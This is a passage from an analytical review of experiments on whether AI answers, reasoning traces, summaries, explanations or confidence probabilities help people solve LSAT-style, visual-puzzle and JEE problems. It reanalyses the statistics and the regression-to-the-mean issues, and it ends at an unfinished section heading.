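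In this dataset, people working alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. People did better than Llama, so the pair's 16-point gain over people alone is also its gain over the better of the two. GPT-4o did 15.5 points better than people, so that pair's 24-point gain over people alone is a gain of roughly 8 points over the model, given the adjustment. Both pairings therefore achieved synergy in the stricter sense of beating the better member alone. With a much stronger model, the same gain over the person would be only augmentation, because the pair would still do worse than the model alone.

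Riedl and Weidmann describe synergy as a gain that comes from the joint process and that neither partner's contribution can account for. They also tested whether people were merely copying a better model. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve by itself. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong, teams were 4.6 points more accurate than if they had always used the answer of whichever partner was likelier to be right on that question. Beating this demanding standard suggests that the conversation itself produced some right answers. Some of them may still have been the model's own work, since a follow-up message gives it another attempt.

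Some people also worked with the models better than others. Those whose messages showed more awareness of what the model knew or needed to know got more right with its help, but were not reliably better alone. It is hard to tell whether this awareness caused the better results, because a detailed message may get a better reply whatever its author was thinking.

The experiment compared working alone with a full conversation and had no answer-only condition, so it can't show what the reasoning contributed. Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to data from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants saw fixed advice and could not reply to it. The gains in that data came almost entirely from questions that the AI got right. On every question that it got wrong, people with the AI's help did worse than people working alone. The teams achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain possible for someone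 who always knew whether to take the person's answer or the AI's. Riedl and Weidmann found that the teams' lead over both the person alone and the AI alone would probably hold for other reviews of the same kind, but with only 20 LSAT questions, the lead was too uncertain to extend to others.

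## Law-test problems with full reasoning traces and with summaries

The pooled analyses could not isolate the effect of a reasoning trace. In May 2026, Fernandes and colleagues published an experiment designed to do so. All participants worked on the same ten problems with a model's help. Some saw only the model's answer, some also saw a summary of its reasoning, and others saw a full trace. The researchers also measured how well the models did on these problems on their own.

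The researchers registered their predictions before collecting any data. They expected the reasoning to improve people's scores and help them judge how well they had done, but it did neither.

### The problems and the displays

In the study, 559 online workers in the United States solved multiple-choice problems in the style of the LSAT's logical reasoning questions. In one problem, they had to pick which of five statements most closely paralleled Voltaire's remark that "common sense is not so common." The best choice is probably that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, since there too the adjective in a familiar phrase doesn't apply. But someone could argue for the statement that good people may lack good sense, and you couldn't prove them wrong by calculation.

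Official LSAT questions can also have more than one conceivable answer. LSAC, which runs the test, says so in its *Logical Reasoning Sample Questions* and tells candidates to pick the best one. By Fok and Weld's argument, a model's reasoning should not help much with such problems, because a reader can hardly verify it without solving the problem.

Participants saw the problem on the left of the screen and a chat window on the right, with a button to copy the problem for pasting into the chat. For each problem, they had to send the model at least one message and wait for the reply. They then chose their own answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They could send as many more messages as they liked.

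The three groups saw different replies:

- The answer-only group (187 people) saw just the final answer.
- The summary group (189 people) saw a short summary of the reasoning, followed by the answer in the same message.
- The full-trace group (183 people) watched the whole trace appear in the chat. A button then let them reveal the final answer.

The first two groups used OpenAI's GPT-5, which dates from August 2025 and ranks 71st of 242 models by ability on Epoch AI's page *GPT-5*. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from the same company. No participant knew which model they had. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten.

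Participants earned eight pounds an hour, and the researchers promised them another 40 pence for correctly estimating their own score, but no bonus for getting the problems right. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people accept fewer wrong answers when correct ones pay more, so these participants may have checked less than people with something at stake.

### Summaries made no difference to the scores

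| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of ten (model alone: 5.00) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Average length of the session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the cleanest because both groups used GPT-5. People who saw summaries scored 0.07 of a problem lower, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.64). Given how much individual scores varied, the data are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 0.37 problems to a gain of about 0.23. Summaries might have helped slightly, but they are unlikely to have added as much as three percentage points.

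People who saw summaries also took 16 minutes longer than the answer-only group, partly because they had more to read and partly because both groups that saw reasoning had to rate it after every problem. The summaries did not make their answers more accurate, but they did trust the model more than the answer-only group did (*p* = 0.011), so a company that judged the display by users' trust would keep it.

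### Full traces lowered the scores, but the cause is unclear

People who saw full traces got on average 0.72 fewer problems right than the answer-only group and 0.65 fewer than the summary group. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, and neither is plausibly due to chance (*p* < 0.001).

One possible explanation is that a long trace persuades people to accept wrong answers. In the full-trace group, 35% described using the model mainly as a source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Fernandes and colleagues compare the traces to the placebo explanations that Eiband and colleagues studied in 2019, which increase trust whether or not people engage with their content. Scores in the full-trace group also varied less (a standard deviation of 1.21, compared with 1.46 in the other groups), as one would expect if more people followed the same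 model.

If persuasion is the cause, the damage depends on how often the model is right. Here the model alone was right half the time, so the formula for the team's accuracy becomes *T* = (*a* + *r*)/2. Keeping a right answer then adds as much to the team's accuracy as correcting a wrong one. The researchers don't report *a* and *r*, but the invented rates below fit the scores of the answer-only and full-trace groups. The last column applies the same rates to a much more accurate model.

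| | *a* | *r* | Team's score, model at 50% | Team's score, model at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.90 | 0.34 | 62% | 87% |
| Full trace | 0.97 | 0.12 | 54.5% | 93% |

At these rates, the same readiness to agree lowers people's scores by 7.5 points with the weaker model and raises them by more than 5 points with the stronger one. Neither group would beat the stronger model, which scores 95% alone. So even if full traces do persuade people, they would not always lower the team's score, and they might have raised it in an experiment with a more accurate model.

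In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, overreliance fell when an explanation made checking easier. On their account, a long trace should help very little, because reading it may take more effort than solving the problem. One participant in the study by Fernandes and colleagues complained that the replies were "so incredibly long", and another asked the model to make them shorter and simpler. About a tenth of the group described the trace as a burden. Fernandes and colleagues think their result counts against the account, but they take it to predict that long, effortful explanations reduce overreliance.

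Sessions with full traces were unexpectedly short, averaging 51 minutes, eight minutes less than sessions with only summaries. People may have skimmed the full traces, but the two models may also have taken different amounts of time to reply.

The length of the text may not have caused the lower scores, because the full-trace group differed from the others in two further ways. One is that it used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5. Each model got five problems right, but they may have failed on different ones, and gpt-oss-20b's mistakes may have been more convincing. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a better test would compare one model's full traces with summaries of those traces.

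The other difference is when people saw the answer. The full-trace group had to read the reasoning first, while the summary group got both together. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have favoured the full traces, since people could form their own view before they saw the model's conclusion. But a trace usually discusses the options and leans towards one of them well before the end. In a preliminary workshop paper on the same experiment, Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the model's argument may fix people's judgment before the answer appears. In that case, seeing the reasoning first would have hurt the full-trace group.

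### Few people compared the reasoning with their own

After the session, participants described how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 21% said they had worked out their own answer and then used the model's reasoning to confirm or challenge it, compared with 29% in the summary group. This difference could be due to chance. One person in the summary group said that when they disagreed with the model, they compared its reasoning with their own and kept their answer if the model's reasoning did not persuade them.

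Fernandes and colleagues describe this way of working as genuine synergy, and they suggest that chatbots should ask people for their own thoughts first. This is sensible because someone with no view of their own has little to compare the reasoning with. But they don't report whether people who worked this way got more problems right, so the experiment gives no evidence that it helped.

An earlier study gives little support either. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 law-test problems and a chat with GPT-4o. Most participants (59%) said they had relied heavily on the chatbot, and 22% had used it to check answers they had worked out themselves. The researchers concluded that these strategies made little difference to people's scores. (Even that is uncertain, because the average scores they list for each strategy don't add up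 to the overall average.)

People's descriptions of their own habits may also be unreliable. In the 2026 experiment, participants rated themselves in a questionnaire on how carefully they planned, monitored and evaluated their work with AI. Those who rated themselves higher overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). Some people who said they had compared the model's reasoning with their own may have done so less thoroughly than they believed.

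### Why everyone thought they had got eight right

All three groups estimated that they had got about eight problems right, but their average scores ranged from 5.46 to 6.18. The correlation between estimates and scores was only about 0.1 in every group, so people who had done well rated themselves hardly any higher than people who had done badly.

Their confidence in individual answers was no more accurate. On average they were 81% to 83% sure of an answer, while 55% to 62% of the answers were right. The researchers also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The answer-only group scored 0.289, the summary group 0.296 and the full-trace group 0.342. All three did worse than the 0.25 a person would get by rating every answer at 50%.

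Fernandes and colleagues attribute the high estimates to processing fluency, or how easily people take in information. In their view, a model's reasoning is well organised and easy to read, and readers mistake that ease for understanding the problem. Readers then feel that they have worked out the answer themselves when they have only followed the model's argument. One participant wrote that the full trace "guided me step by step" and made them more confident in their choice.

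Older evidence suggests that ease can mislead people in this way. Koriat and Bjork found in 2005 that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent, according to a summary in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026). A person struggling with a hard problem gets constant reminders that they might be wrong. Instant, fluent answers from an AI weaken those reminders, as *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes, and people then accept answers they might otherwise have checked.

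To test this explanation on their own data, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants to rate how interesting and exciting the chat was, from −3 to +3. Both groups that saw reasoning rated it about 1.3, while the answer-only group rated it 0.7. People who enjoyed the chat more also overestimated their scores more, and once the researchers accounted for enjoyment, trust was no longer clearly related to overestimation. They concluded that the reasoning makes the chat more pleasant and that people take this as a sign that they did well.

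This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured enjoyment, not ease of reading. The influence could also run the other way, since people who believe they are getting everything right may enjoy the task more. Even at face value, the effect is small. In the researchers' model, the path through enjoyment accounts for about 0.14 of a problem, while the full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group.

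A more serious problem is that the people who saw no reasoning rated themselves just as highly. The full-trace group overestimated their scores by the most (2.44 problems, compared with 1.96 for the summary group and 1.74 for the answer-only group). But the full-trace and answer-only groups gave nearly identical estimates, so the significant gap between them arose because the full-trace group scored lower.

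People in the answer-only group could hardly tell how well they had done. Those who scored 0.72 lower rated themselves only about 0.08 lower. The full-trace group's estimates would therefore have stayed close to eight even if the traces had no effect on how people judged themselves. So a defender of the account can't argue that the fluent text must have hidden the full-trace group's mistakes just because they did worse without noticing.

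People also overestimate their scores without AI. In the second part of the 2024 study, 207 people solved the 20 problems alone. On average, they thought they had got 13.6 right but had got 9.7, an overestimate of 3.9, compared with 3.8 for people who worked with GPT-4o. The law-test experiments show that people working with a model judge their own performance poorly, and that seeing its reasoning doesn't correct this. They don't show that fluent reasoning adds to the overestimate, though it may in some settings.

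### Whether the groups showed synergy

All three groups scored above the models' 5.00, and in each case the researchers' test rules out chance variation among participants as the explanation. The full-trace group's 5.46 was clearly above 5.00 by this test, which contradicts the researchers' statement in their discussion that the group "sat at the model-alone benchmark".

Synergy requires beating both the model alone and people alone, and the experiment had no group of people working alone. As a rough guide, the unaided group in the 2024 study got 49% of the problems right. In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, a much larger sample of 3,543 people got 47% on the same problems without AI. If the ten problems in the new experiment were equally hard, unaided people would have scored a little under five, and all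 three groups would have shown synergy.

The law-test problems may not have been equally hard for people and models. The researchers picked them so that two particular models would fail half of them, and nobody knows how hard people find such problems. If people would have scored 6.5 on their own, every group did worse than it would have without help.

### The model may have scored more than five in the sessions

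The model-alone score is also open to doubt. Participants saw new replies to their messages, not stored copies of the answers the models gave when the researchers selected the problems. The new replies could differ from those answers because language models choose their words partly at random, and because participants could word their messages as they liked or ask again.

Suppose, for example, that researchers test a model once on 23 problems. Over repeated trials, it would always get 16 right, always get 3 wrong, and get each of the other 4 right half the time. In this trial it gets 2 of those 4 right, for a total of 18 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The researchers want ten problems on which the model scores 50%, so they keep the 5 it got wrong and add 5 that it always gets right.

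Participants now put these ten problems to the model again. It gets the same 5 right and fails the 3 that it always fails. The other 2 failures were due to chance, and on average the model gets one of them right the second time. It therefore scores 6 on average, and so does a participant who copies every answer. That participant appears to beat the model by one problem because the model's recorded score is the 5 from its first attempt.

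This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Lucky right answers have the opposite effect. But if a model gets most problems right and researchers pick a set on which it fails half, that set will usually contain more unlucky wrong answers than lucky right ones.

GPT-5 scores 99.1% on logical reasoning questions from official tests, according to Wizwand's benchmark table *Logical Reasoning and Reading Comprehension on LSAT PT 150–159*, so problems that it fails half the time are very unusual. On some of them, the model's answer may vary between attempts. Others may have two defensible answers, in which case a participant who "corrects" the model may only be agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key.

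There is some evidence against a large effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* tested eight reasoning models on official LSAT questions and found that sampling several responses to each question made no meaningful difference to performance. But those questions weren't selected because the models had failed them. When a model gets 99% of questions right, its score can hardly vary, and its answers are more likely to change on the few questions it sometimes fails.

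How much luck affected the choice of problems depends on how often the researchers ran the models when choosing them. Over many runs, most of the luck would have averaged out. In the 2024 study, they ran GPT-4o 100 times and reported an average of 13.65 out of 20. They don't give the number of runs for the 2026 experiment. Both models scored exactly five, which would be natural if each model answered the problems once, or if its answers hardly ever changed. Regression to the mean is a problem only in the first case.

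The 2024 results also give some reason to suspect that GPT-5 was right more than half the time in the sessions. That study used an existing set of problems and the average of 100 runs, and people with GPT-4o scored slightly below the model in both parts (12.98 and 13.31, against 13.65). If people keep 90% of a model's right answers, the 13.31 implies that they corrected about 16% of GPT-4o's wrong answers, while the answer-only group's 6.18 implies that they corrected about 34% of GPT-5's. People could have become twice as good at correcting a newer model while seeing less of its reasoning, but higher GPT-5 accuracy in the sessions is a simpler explanation. The different problems might also account for some of the change.

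If GPT-5 averaged 6 out of 10 when participants used it, the apparent gain over the model would shrink from 1.18 problems to 0.18 in the answer-only group and from 1.11 to 0.11 in the summary group. If it averaged 6.3, both groups would have done worse than the model alone. The comparison between these two groups would still be valid, because both used the same model on the same problems.

The full-trace result is more vulnerable. Two models that both score five on a selected set may score differently when people ask them the same questions again. If more of GPT-5's failures were bad luck, its score would rise more than gpt-oss-20b's, and the people using GPT-5 would score higher even if everyone just copied the model's answers. A difference between the models could therefore explain some or all of the apparent harm from full traces.

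The researchers recorded every chat, so they could check this without recruiting more people. They could mark the models' answers to calculate each model's actual score in the sessions. They could also count how often each group kept a right answer or replaced a wrong one, which would show whether people who read full traces had become worse at catching mistakes or had only received worse answers.

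## Law-test questions and visual puzzles with short explanations

A smaller law-test experiment by Cohen and colleagues in April 2026 found the opposite. Students who read GPT-5's short explanations got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only its answers. GPT-5 alone got 60%. This is the clearest evidence that written explanations can help people and the model do better together than the model alone, but the test had only ten questions.

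### What the students saw

Eighty students, in four groups of 20, each answered ten four-option questions. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four. All the students saw GPT-5's answers, and one group saw nothing else. Of the other three groups, one also saw GPT-5's explanations, one saw explanations by a human expert, and one saw probabilities (GPT-5's stated confidence in each option). Bansal and colleagues had written the expert explanations for their 2021 experiment.

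GPT-5's explanations were much shorter than a reasoning trace. The researchers prompted it to write one or two sentences on each of the four options, summarizing the option and describing how it relates to the argument. They showed the students this text unedited.

Because the text covered every option, it could help a student even when the model had chosen wrongly. Suppose a shop sold more umbrellas after moving next to a station, and a question asks which fact would weaken the conclusion that the move caused the rise. The model wrongly picks the fact that the old shop was larger. But under another option, the model also writes that an unusually wet spring would be a different cause for the rise. A student who reads that line may see that this option is the better answer.

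### Students kept more right answers and corrected more wrong ones

| Shown with GPT-5's answer | Right answers out of 200 | Score | Compared with GPT-5 alone (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 97 | 48.5% | −11.5 points |
| Probabilities | 94 | 47.0% | −13 points |
| Expert explanations | 111 | 55.5% | −4.5 points |
| GPT-5's explanations | 145 | 72.5% | +12.5 points |

The students who read GPT-5's explanations scored significantly higher than every other group (*p* < .001), and their scores overlapped little with the others'. If you picked one student at random from that group and one from another, the chance of the first scoring higher would be 70 to 74 percentage points greater than the chance of the first scoring lower.

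The answer-only group kept 62.5% of the model's right answers (*a*) and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones (*r*). The group with GPT-5's explanations kept 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. With the model at 60%, the formula *T* = *ap* + *r*(1 − *p*) gives the two scores:

Answer only: 0.625 × 0.6 + 0.275 × 0.4 = 0.375 + 0.110 = 48.5%

With explanations: 0.892 × 0.6 + 0.475 × 0.4 = 0.535 + 0.190 = 72.5%

Of the 24-point gain, 16 points come from keeping more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones.

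The 8 points matter more for the question of synergy, because persuasion alone can't produce them. If the explanations had only persuaded students to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, raising *a* from 62.5% to 89.2% would have required persuading 71% of the students who would otherwise have rejected a right answer. Persuading the same share of those who would otherwise have corrected a wrong one would have lowered *r* from 27.5% to about 8%, and the group would have scored 57%, just below the model. Instead, *r* rose to 47.5%. Students with explanations seem to have been better at telling when the model was wrong, or at finding the right answer once they doubted it.

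Campagner and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can end up right when the AI is wrong. The person may have started with the right answer and kept it, or started with a wrong answer and then switched to the right one. Explanations of every option could help with either. The recovery rate counts only final answers, so it doesn't show which happened.

The answer-only group scored oddly low. These students rejected more than a third of the model's right answers, and they would have scored 11.5 points higher by copying it. They may have ignored the model. Students who ignore it will still reach some of the same right answers on their own, so 62.5% and 27.5% could be what this group would have scored without help on the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong. If so, much of the benefit of the explanations came from getting students to consider the model's advice at all.

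The law test had no group working without the model, so it can't establish synergy in the full sense either. The 2021 experiment gives a rough idea of how people do on such questions without help. Bansal and colleagues recorded 67% in their pilot study, and unaided people in the main experiment got 58%, according to Riedl and Weidmann. The explanation group's 72.5% is above both figures, but the students were different people from those tested in 2021, and their ten questions may have been harder or easier than the 2021 set as a whole.

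### Why GPT-5's explanations did better than the expert's

Cohen and colleagues think the explanations helped because they were in the same form as the task. A law-test question is an argument in words, so a reader can compare it directly with an explanation in words. This may partly explain why explanations helped more on the law test than on the visual puzzles described below. But the expert's explanations were also in words, and students who were given them scored below the model.

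A likelier reason is that the two sets of explanations had different purposes. The 2021 researchers wrote the expert explanation of each wrong option as a case for choosing it. GPT-5 was prompted to explain how each option related to the argument in the question, so it could point out that an option was irrelevant. A reader looking for a mistake would learn more from that than from advocacy. Nobody has tested this directly, and GPT-5 may also have written better explanations.

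The students' ratings partly matched their scores. The students rated GPT-5's explanations clearer than the expert's (*p* = .012). Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but with 20 students in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. By contrast, summaries in the May experiment by Fernandes and colleagues raised trust but not scores.

### What ten questions can establish

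If the 200 answers in each group were independent, the gain over showing answers alone would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. Under that assumption, another 20 students answering the same questions would very probably show a large benefit.

It is much less certain that the effect would hold on other questions. The students corrected 38 of the model's 80 wrong answers with explanations and 22 without them, and all 80 came from four questions. A single question whose explanation revealed the right option could account for all 16 extra corrections. Statistical tests that compare students don't allow for this, because they treat the questions as fixed. For the same reason, Riedl and Weidmann could not extend the 2021 law-test result to new questions, even though that experiment had twice as many questions.

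The statistical test for recovery is also in doubt. Cohen and colleagues report the same statistic (22.30) for the differences in accuracy and in recovery. Two separate measures would rarely agree to two decimal places, so one figure may be a copy of the other. The recovery rates fit the total scores exactly, so this affects only how confident we can be that the difference in recovery wasn't due to chance.

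### The choice of questions decides whether the team beats the model

At the explanation group's rates, the team does worse than the model alone when the model's accuracy is above 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.108), or about 81%. For the answer-only group, this break-even point is about 42%.

GPT-5 gets nearly all ordinary law-test questions right. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, it answered 92% to 95% of official logical reasoning questions correctly even with its thinking switched off. It scored 60% here only because of the questions the researchers chose.

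The researchers had a good reason to choose the questions this way. If a model gets 99% of questions right, most people who answer ten questions never see it make a mistake, so an experimenter can't measure how often they would correct one. Picking questions that the model gets wrong more often makes *r* measurable, but it also determines whether the team does better than the model alone. Suppose the researchers had picked nine questions that GPT-5 got right and one that it got wrong, and the students had kept and corrected answers at the same rates. The explanation group would have scored 85%, five points below the 90% that GPT-5 scored alone.

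The comparison between the two groups of students is less sensitive to this. Explanations raised both *a* and *r*, so if those rates stay fixed, the explanation group does better than the answer-only group whatever the model's accuracy.

But the rates would probably not stay fixed. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the formula gives 87% for the explanation group and 61% for the answer-only group. The second figure is hard to believe, since people who found the model nearly always right would surely stop rejecting a third of its answers. Riedl and Weidmann found that people in the 2021 data differed nearly as much in how often they deferred to the AI as in how good their own judgment was. They point out that a person's score with the AI should therefore change when the AI's error rate changes.

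The recovery rate would probably change too. In one experiment in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for target letters while a simulated AI program drew boxes around likely ones. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. This resembles the "dominance trap", which Campagner and colleagues found in clinical case studies.

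These changes move the break-even point in opposite directions. If students kept 99% of right answers and still corrected 47.5% of wrong ones, they would improve on any model with accuracy below about 98%. If they kept 99% but corrected only 10%, the break-even point would be about 91%. The 81% break-even point describes these students with a model that was wrong on four questions in ten, so it isn't a general limit.

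Selection can also make the model's mistakes unusual. The expert explanations exist for only 20 questions, so at least the group that saw them must have answered questions from that set. At its usual error rates, GPT-5 would miss at most one or two of the 20, but the researchers needed four wrong answers. The request for very short comments may have made GPT-5 less accurate, or some of the questions may have more than one defensible answer.

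### Visual puzzles, where explanations raised only confidence

Cohen and colleagues also ran two experiments with visual puzzles from a collection called RAVEN. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver works out how the shapes change from panel to panel and picks the missing panel from eight options.

In the first experiment, 27 people received the AI's help in stages. Seeing its answer made them more accurate. Seeing an explanation as well made them more confident but no more accurate. Cohen and colleagues call this the "persuasion paradox". The same people answered at each stage, so differences between groups can't explain the result. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, which could also affect the result.

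The second experiment had 100 people in five groups of 20. One group worked without AI. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with one of these additions:

- a written explanation
- a heatmap, which marks the parts of the picture that most affected the AI's answer
- the AI's probability for each of the eight options

The researchers again chose ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six. None of the additions significantly improved on showing the answer alone. People shown probabilities had the highest average score. They corrected 30 of 80 wrong AI answers (37.5%), while people shown written explanations corrected 13 of 80 (16.2%). This difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .055).

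The two groups also saw answers from different models. The answers with explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, and those with probabilities came from DCNet, a program that processes the puzzle images directly. The groups therefore saw different mistakes, often on different puzzles. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot, in which case people would have corrected more of them even without probabilities. Cohen and colleagues write in their discussion that explanations "underperform" probabilities on the puzzles. In the abstract of the paper, which they have revised since April, they make a more cautious claim, and the evidence supports only this one: scores were numerically highest with probabilities, but no addition significantly beat the answer alone.

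The researchers suggest that explanations failed on the puzzles because people had to translate sentences into pictures. That is plausible, but a description such as "each row gains one triangle" is also easy to check against the grid, so explanations should have helped if checking were all that mattered. People may not have bothered to check, or Claude's descriptions may have been too vague.

### When probabilities help

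People can read a probability in a second and use it to decide which answers to check. If a model gives 95% for its answer to one question and 30% for its answer to another, a person with limited time can check the second. They still have to solve that problem themselves, because the probability doesn't show what is wrong with the answer, but they have fewer problems to solve.

This works only if the numbers are lower when the model is wrong. DCNet's probabilities were often spread over several options, and they followed its accuracy fairly closely. On the law test, GPT-5 usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong, so students could hardly use the numbers to judge its answers. They scored 47.0%, no better than with the answer alone. DCNet's probabilities were also calculated from its internal scores for the eight options, whereas GPT-5 wrote its numbers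 in reply to the prompt. The law test therefore shows that uninformative probabilities don't help, but it is a poor test of probabilities in general.

Cohen and colleagues also used DCNet's probabilities in a rule that chose between the person's answer and the model's. It selected the model's answer if the model's most probable option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. The rule scored 69.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone.

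The researchers applied the rule to existing answers from the 20 people who had seen the probabilities. They fixed the 10-point threshold before looking at how those people had done, which guards against picking the threshold that happened to work best. But a lead of 9.5 points is only 19 answers out of 200, so a single puzzle that DCNet got wrong and 19 of the 20 people got right would be enough to produce it. The researchers did not try the rule on the law test, because GPT-5's confidence was so high that the rule would rarely have used the student's answer.

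### Why the two law-test experiments disagree

Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of GPT-5's reasoning made almost no difference to people's scores, whereas the explanations in Cohen's experiment added 24 points. But relative to the model's recorded score, people who read some reasoning did about equally well in the two experiments.

| Points above or below the model's recorded score | Answer only | With summary or explanation |
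|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | +11.8 | +11.1 |
| Cohen and colleagues | −11.5 | +12.5 |

Nearly all of the difference between the results comes from people who saw only answers. The online workers in the May experiment seem to have used GPT-5's answers well, but Cohen's students did not.

Model strength doesn't explain the difference between the results, because both experiments used GPT-5 for these groups. Its recorded accuracy was 60% in one and 50% in the other, but this matters little because, at 50%, the rates of Cohen's students would still give 68% with explanations and 45% without, a gap of 23 points. Chance differences between participants are also an unlikely explanation. The May data are compatible with a gain of at most about two points from summaries, while even a cautious reading of Cohen's data puts the gain from explanations above ten points.

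Another possibility is that GPT-5 did better in the May sessions than its recorded score, because participants asked it each question again. Its mistakes on law-test questions often disappear when someone asks again. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, it answered 1,037 official questions five times each. It got about 28 wrong the first time, but its most common answer over the five attempts was right on 18 of those. Whenever its first answer was right, its most common answer was right too.

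If that happened in May, the summary group's lead over the model was partly or wholly an illusion, and its resemblance to the lead of Cohen's students is a coincidence. Cohen's students can't have gained in this way, because they saw stored answers that were right exactly six times in ten. (GPT-5 might still have beaten 60% on a second attempt at their questions, so they beat a particular set of its answers, and perhaps not the model at its best.)

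The remaining differences all changed together, so neither dataset can separate them:

- **The text.** A summary follows the reasoning that led to the model's answer. Cohen's explanations commented on every option, including the right one when the model had missed it.
- **The chat.** The May participants had to ask the model about every problem, so they may have been readier to use its answer than students who found one already on the screen.
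- **The people and the questions.** Cohen's participants were students, and the May participants were online workers with an average age of 41. They also answered different questions.

The difference in text matters most for designers, and it would be easy to test. Researchers could show three groups the same stored model answers, the first with nothing added, the second with a summary of the reasoning and the third with a comment on each option. A fourth group working without the model would show whether any of the three achieved synergy.

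## Judging answers to problems one cannot solve

Someone working on a law-test question can usually form a view to compare with the model's, but many readers can't do this on a hard physics problem and must judge the answer almost entirely by the displayed reasoning. Palod and colleagues designed their May 2026 experiment to study this situation. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough science to follow some of the reasoning, but few could have solved the problems.

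Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and said whether each answer was right. The researchers chose the problems so that four of the eight answers were right, and they paid 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the problems were the same for everyone. There were five groups of 25 people:

- The answer-only group saw no reasoning.
- The trace group saw R1's full reasoning trace.
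- The summary group saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, written by another model.
- The one-sided group saw an after-the-fact case for the answer, also within 250 words.
- The two-sided group saw an after-the-fact case for the answer and another against it, within 250 words each.

| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
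| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Someone who accepted every answer, or tossed a coin, would have made 50% correct judgments. (The published tables disagree slightly, so the third column is up to 1.3 points away from what the first two imply.)

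### Whether the traces informed people or only persuaded them

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures for traces don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations slightly better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by about four points, but acceptance of right answers rose by nearly 14.

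Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use a standard method for separating discrimination from a general readiness to say yes. Let *H* be the share of right answers that people accept and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

where *Z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of zero means that people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means that they say yes more readily.

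In the engineering-exam data, *d′* is 0.16 for answers alone, 0.39 for summaries, 0.44 for one-sided explanations, 0.54 for arguments on both sides and 0.57 for traces. People shown traces therefore discriminated best, though only slightly better than those shown arguments on both sides. But the traces seem to have persuaded people as well as informed them, because *c* fell from −0.18 with answers alone to −0.39 with traces, which means people were readier to accept any answer, right or wrong. This offset the better discrimination, so people accepted 54% of wrong answers with or without traces.

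Other experiments have also found that help from an AI can persuade people without improving their judgment. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, and most groups had help from an AI. Compared with people who had no help, *c* was 0.19 lower for those who saw the AI's recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. Their *d′* did not differ significantly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right.

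The apparent benefit of traces could also be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Even if all these judgments were independent, the trace group's lead of 6.6 points in correct judgments would have a margin of error of about 10 points, and the 14.6-point rise in accepted right answers would have a margin of about 13. But half the judgments concern the same four problems, so they may not be independent. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

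After each judgment, people also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages imply that people had accepted 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they called the trace helpful, compared with 53% and 22% when they called it unhelpful. Perhaps people are less critical when a trace reads well than when it is muddled, which might explain how traces can both inform and persuade. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may also have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

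### Why "false trust" is a poor measure

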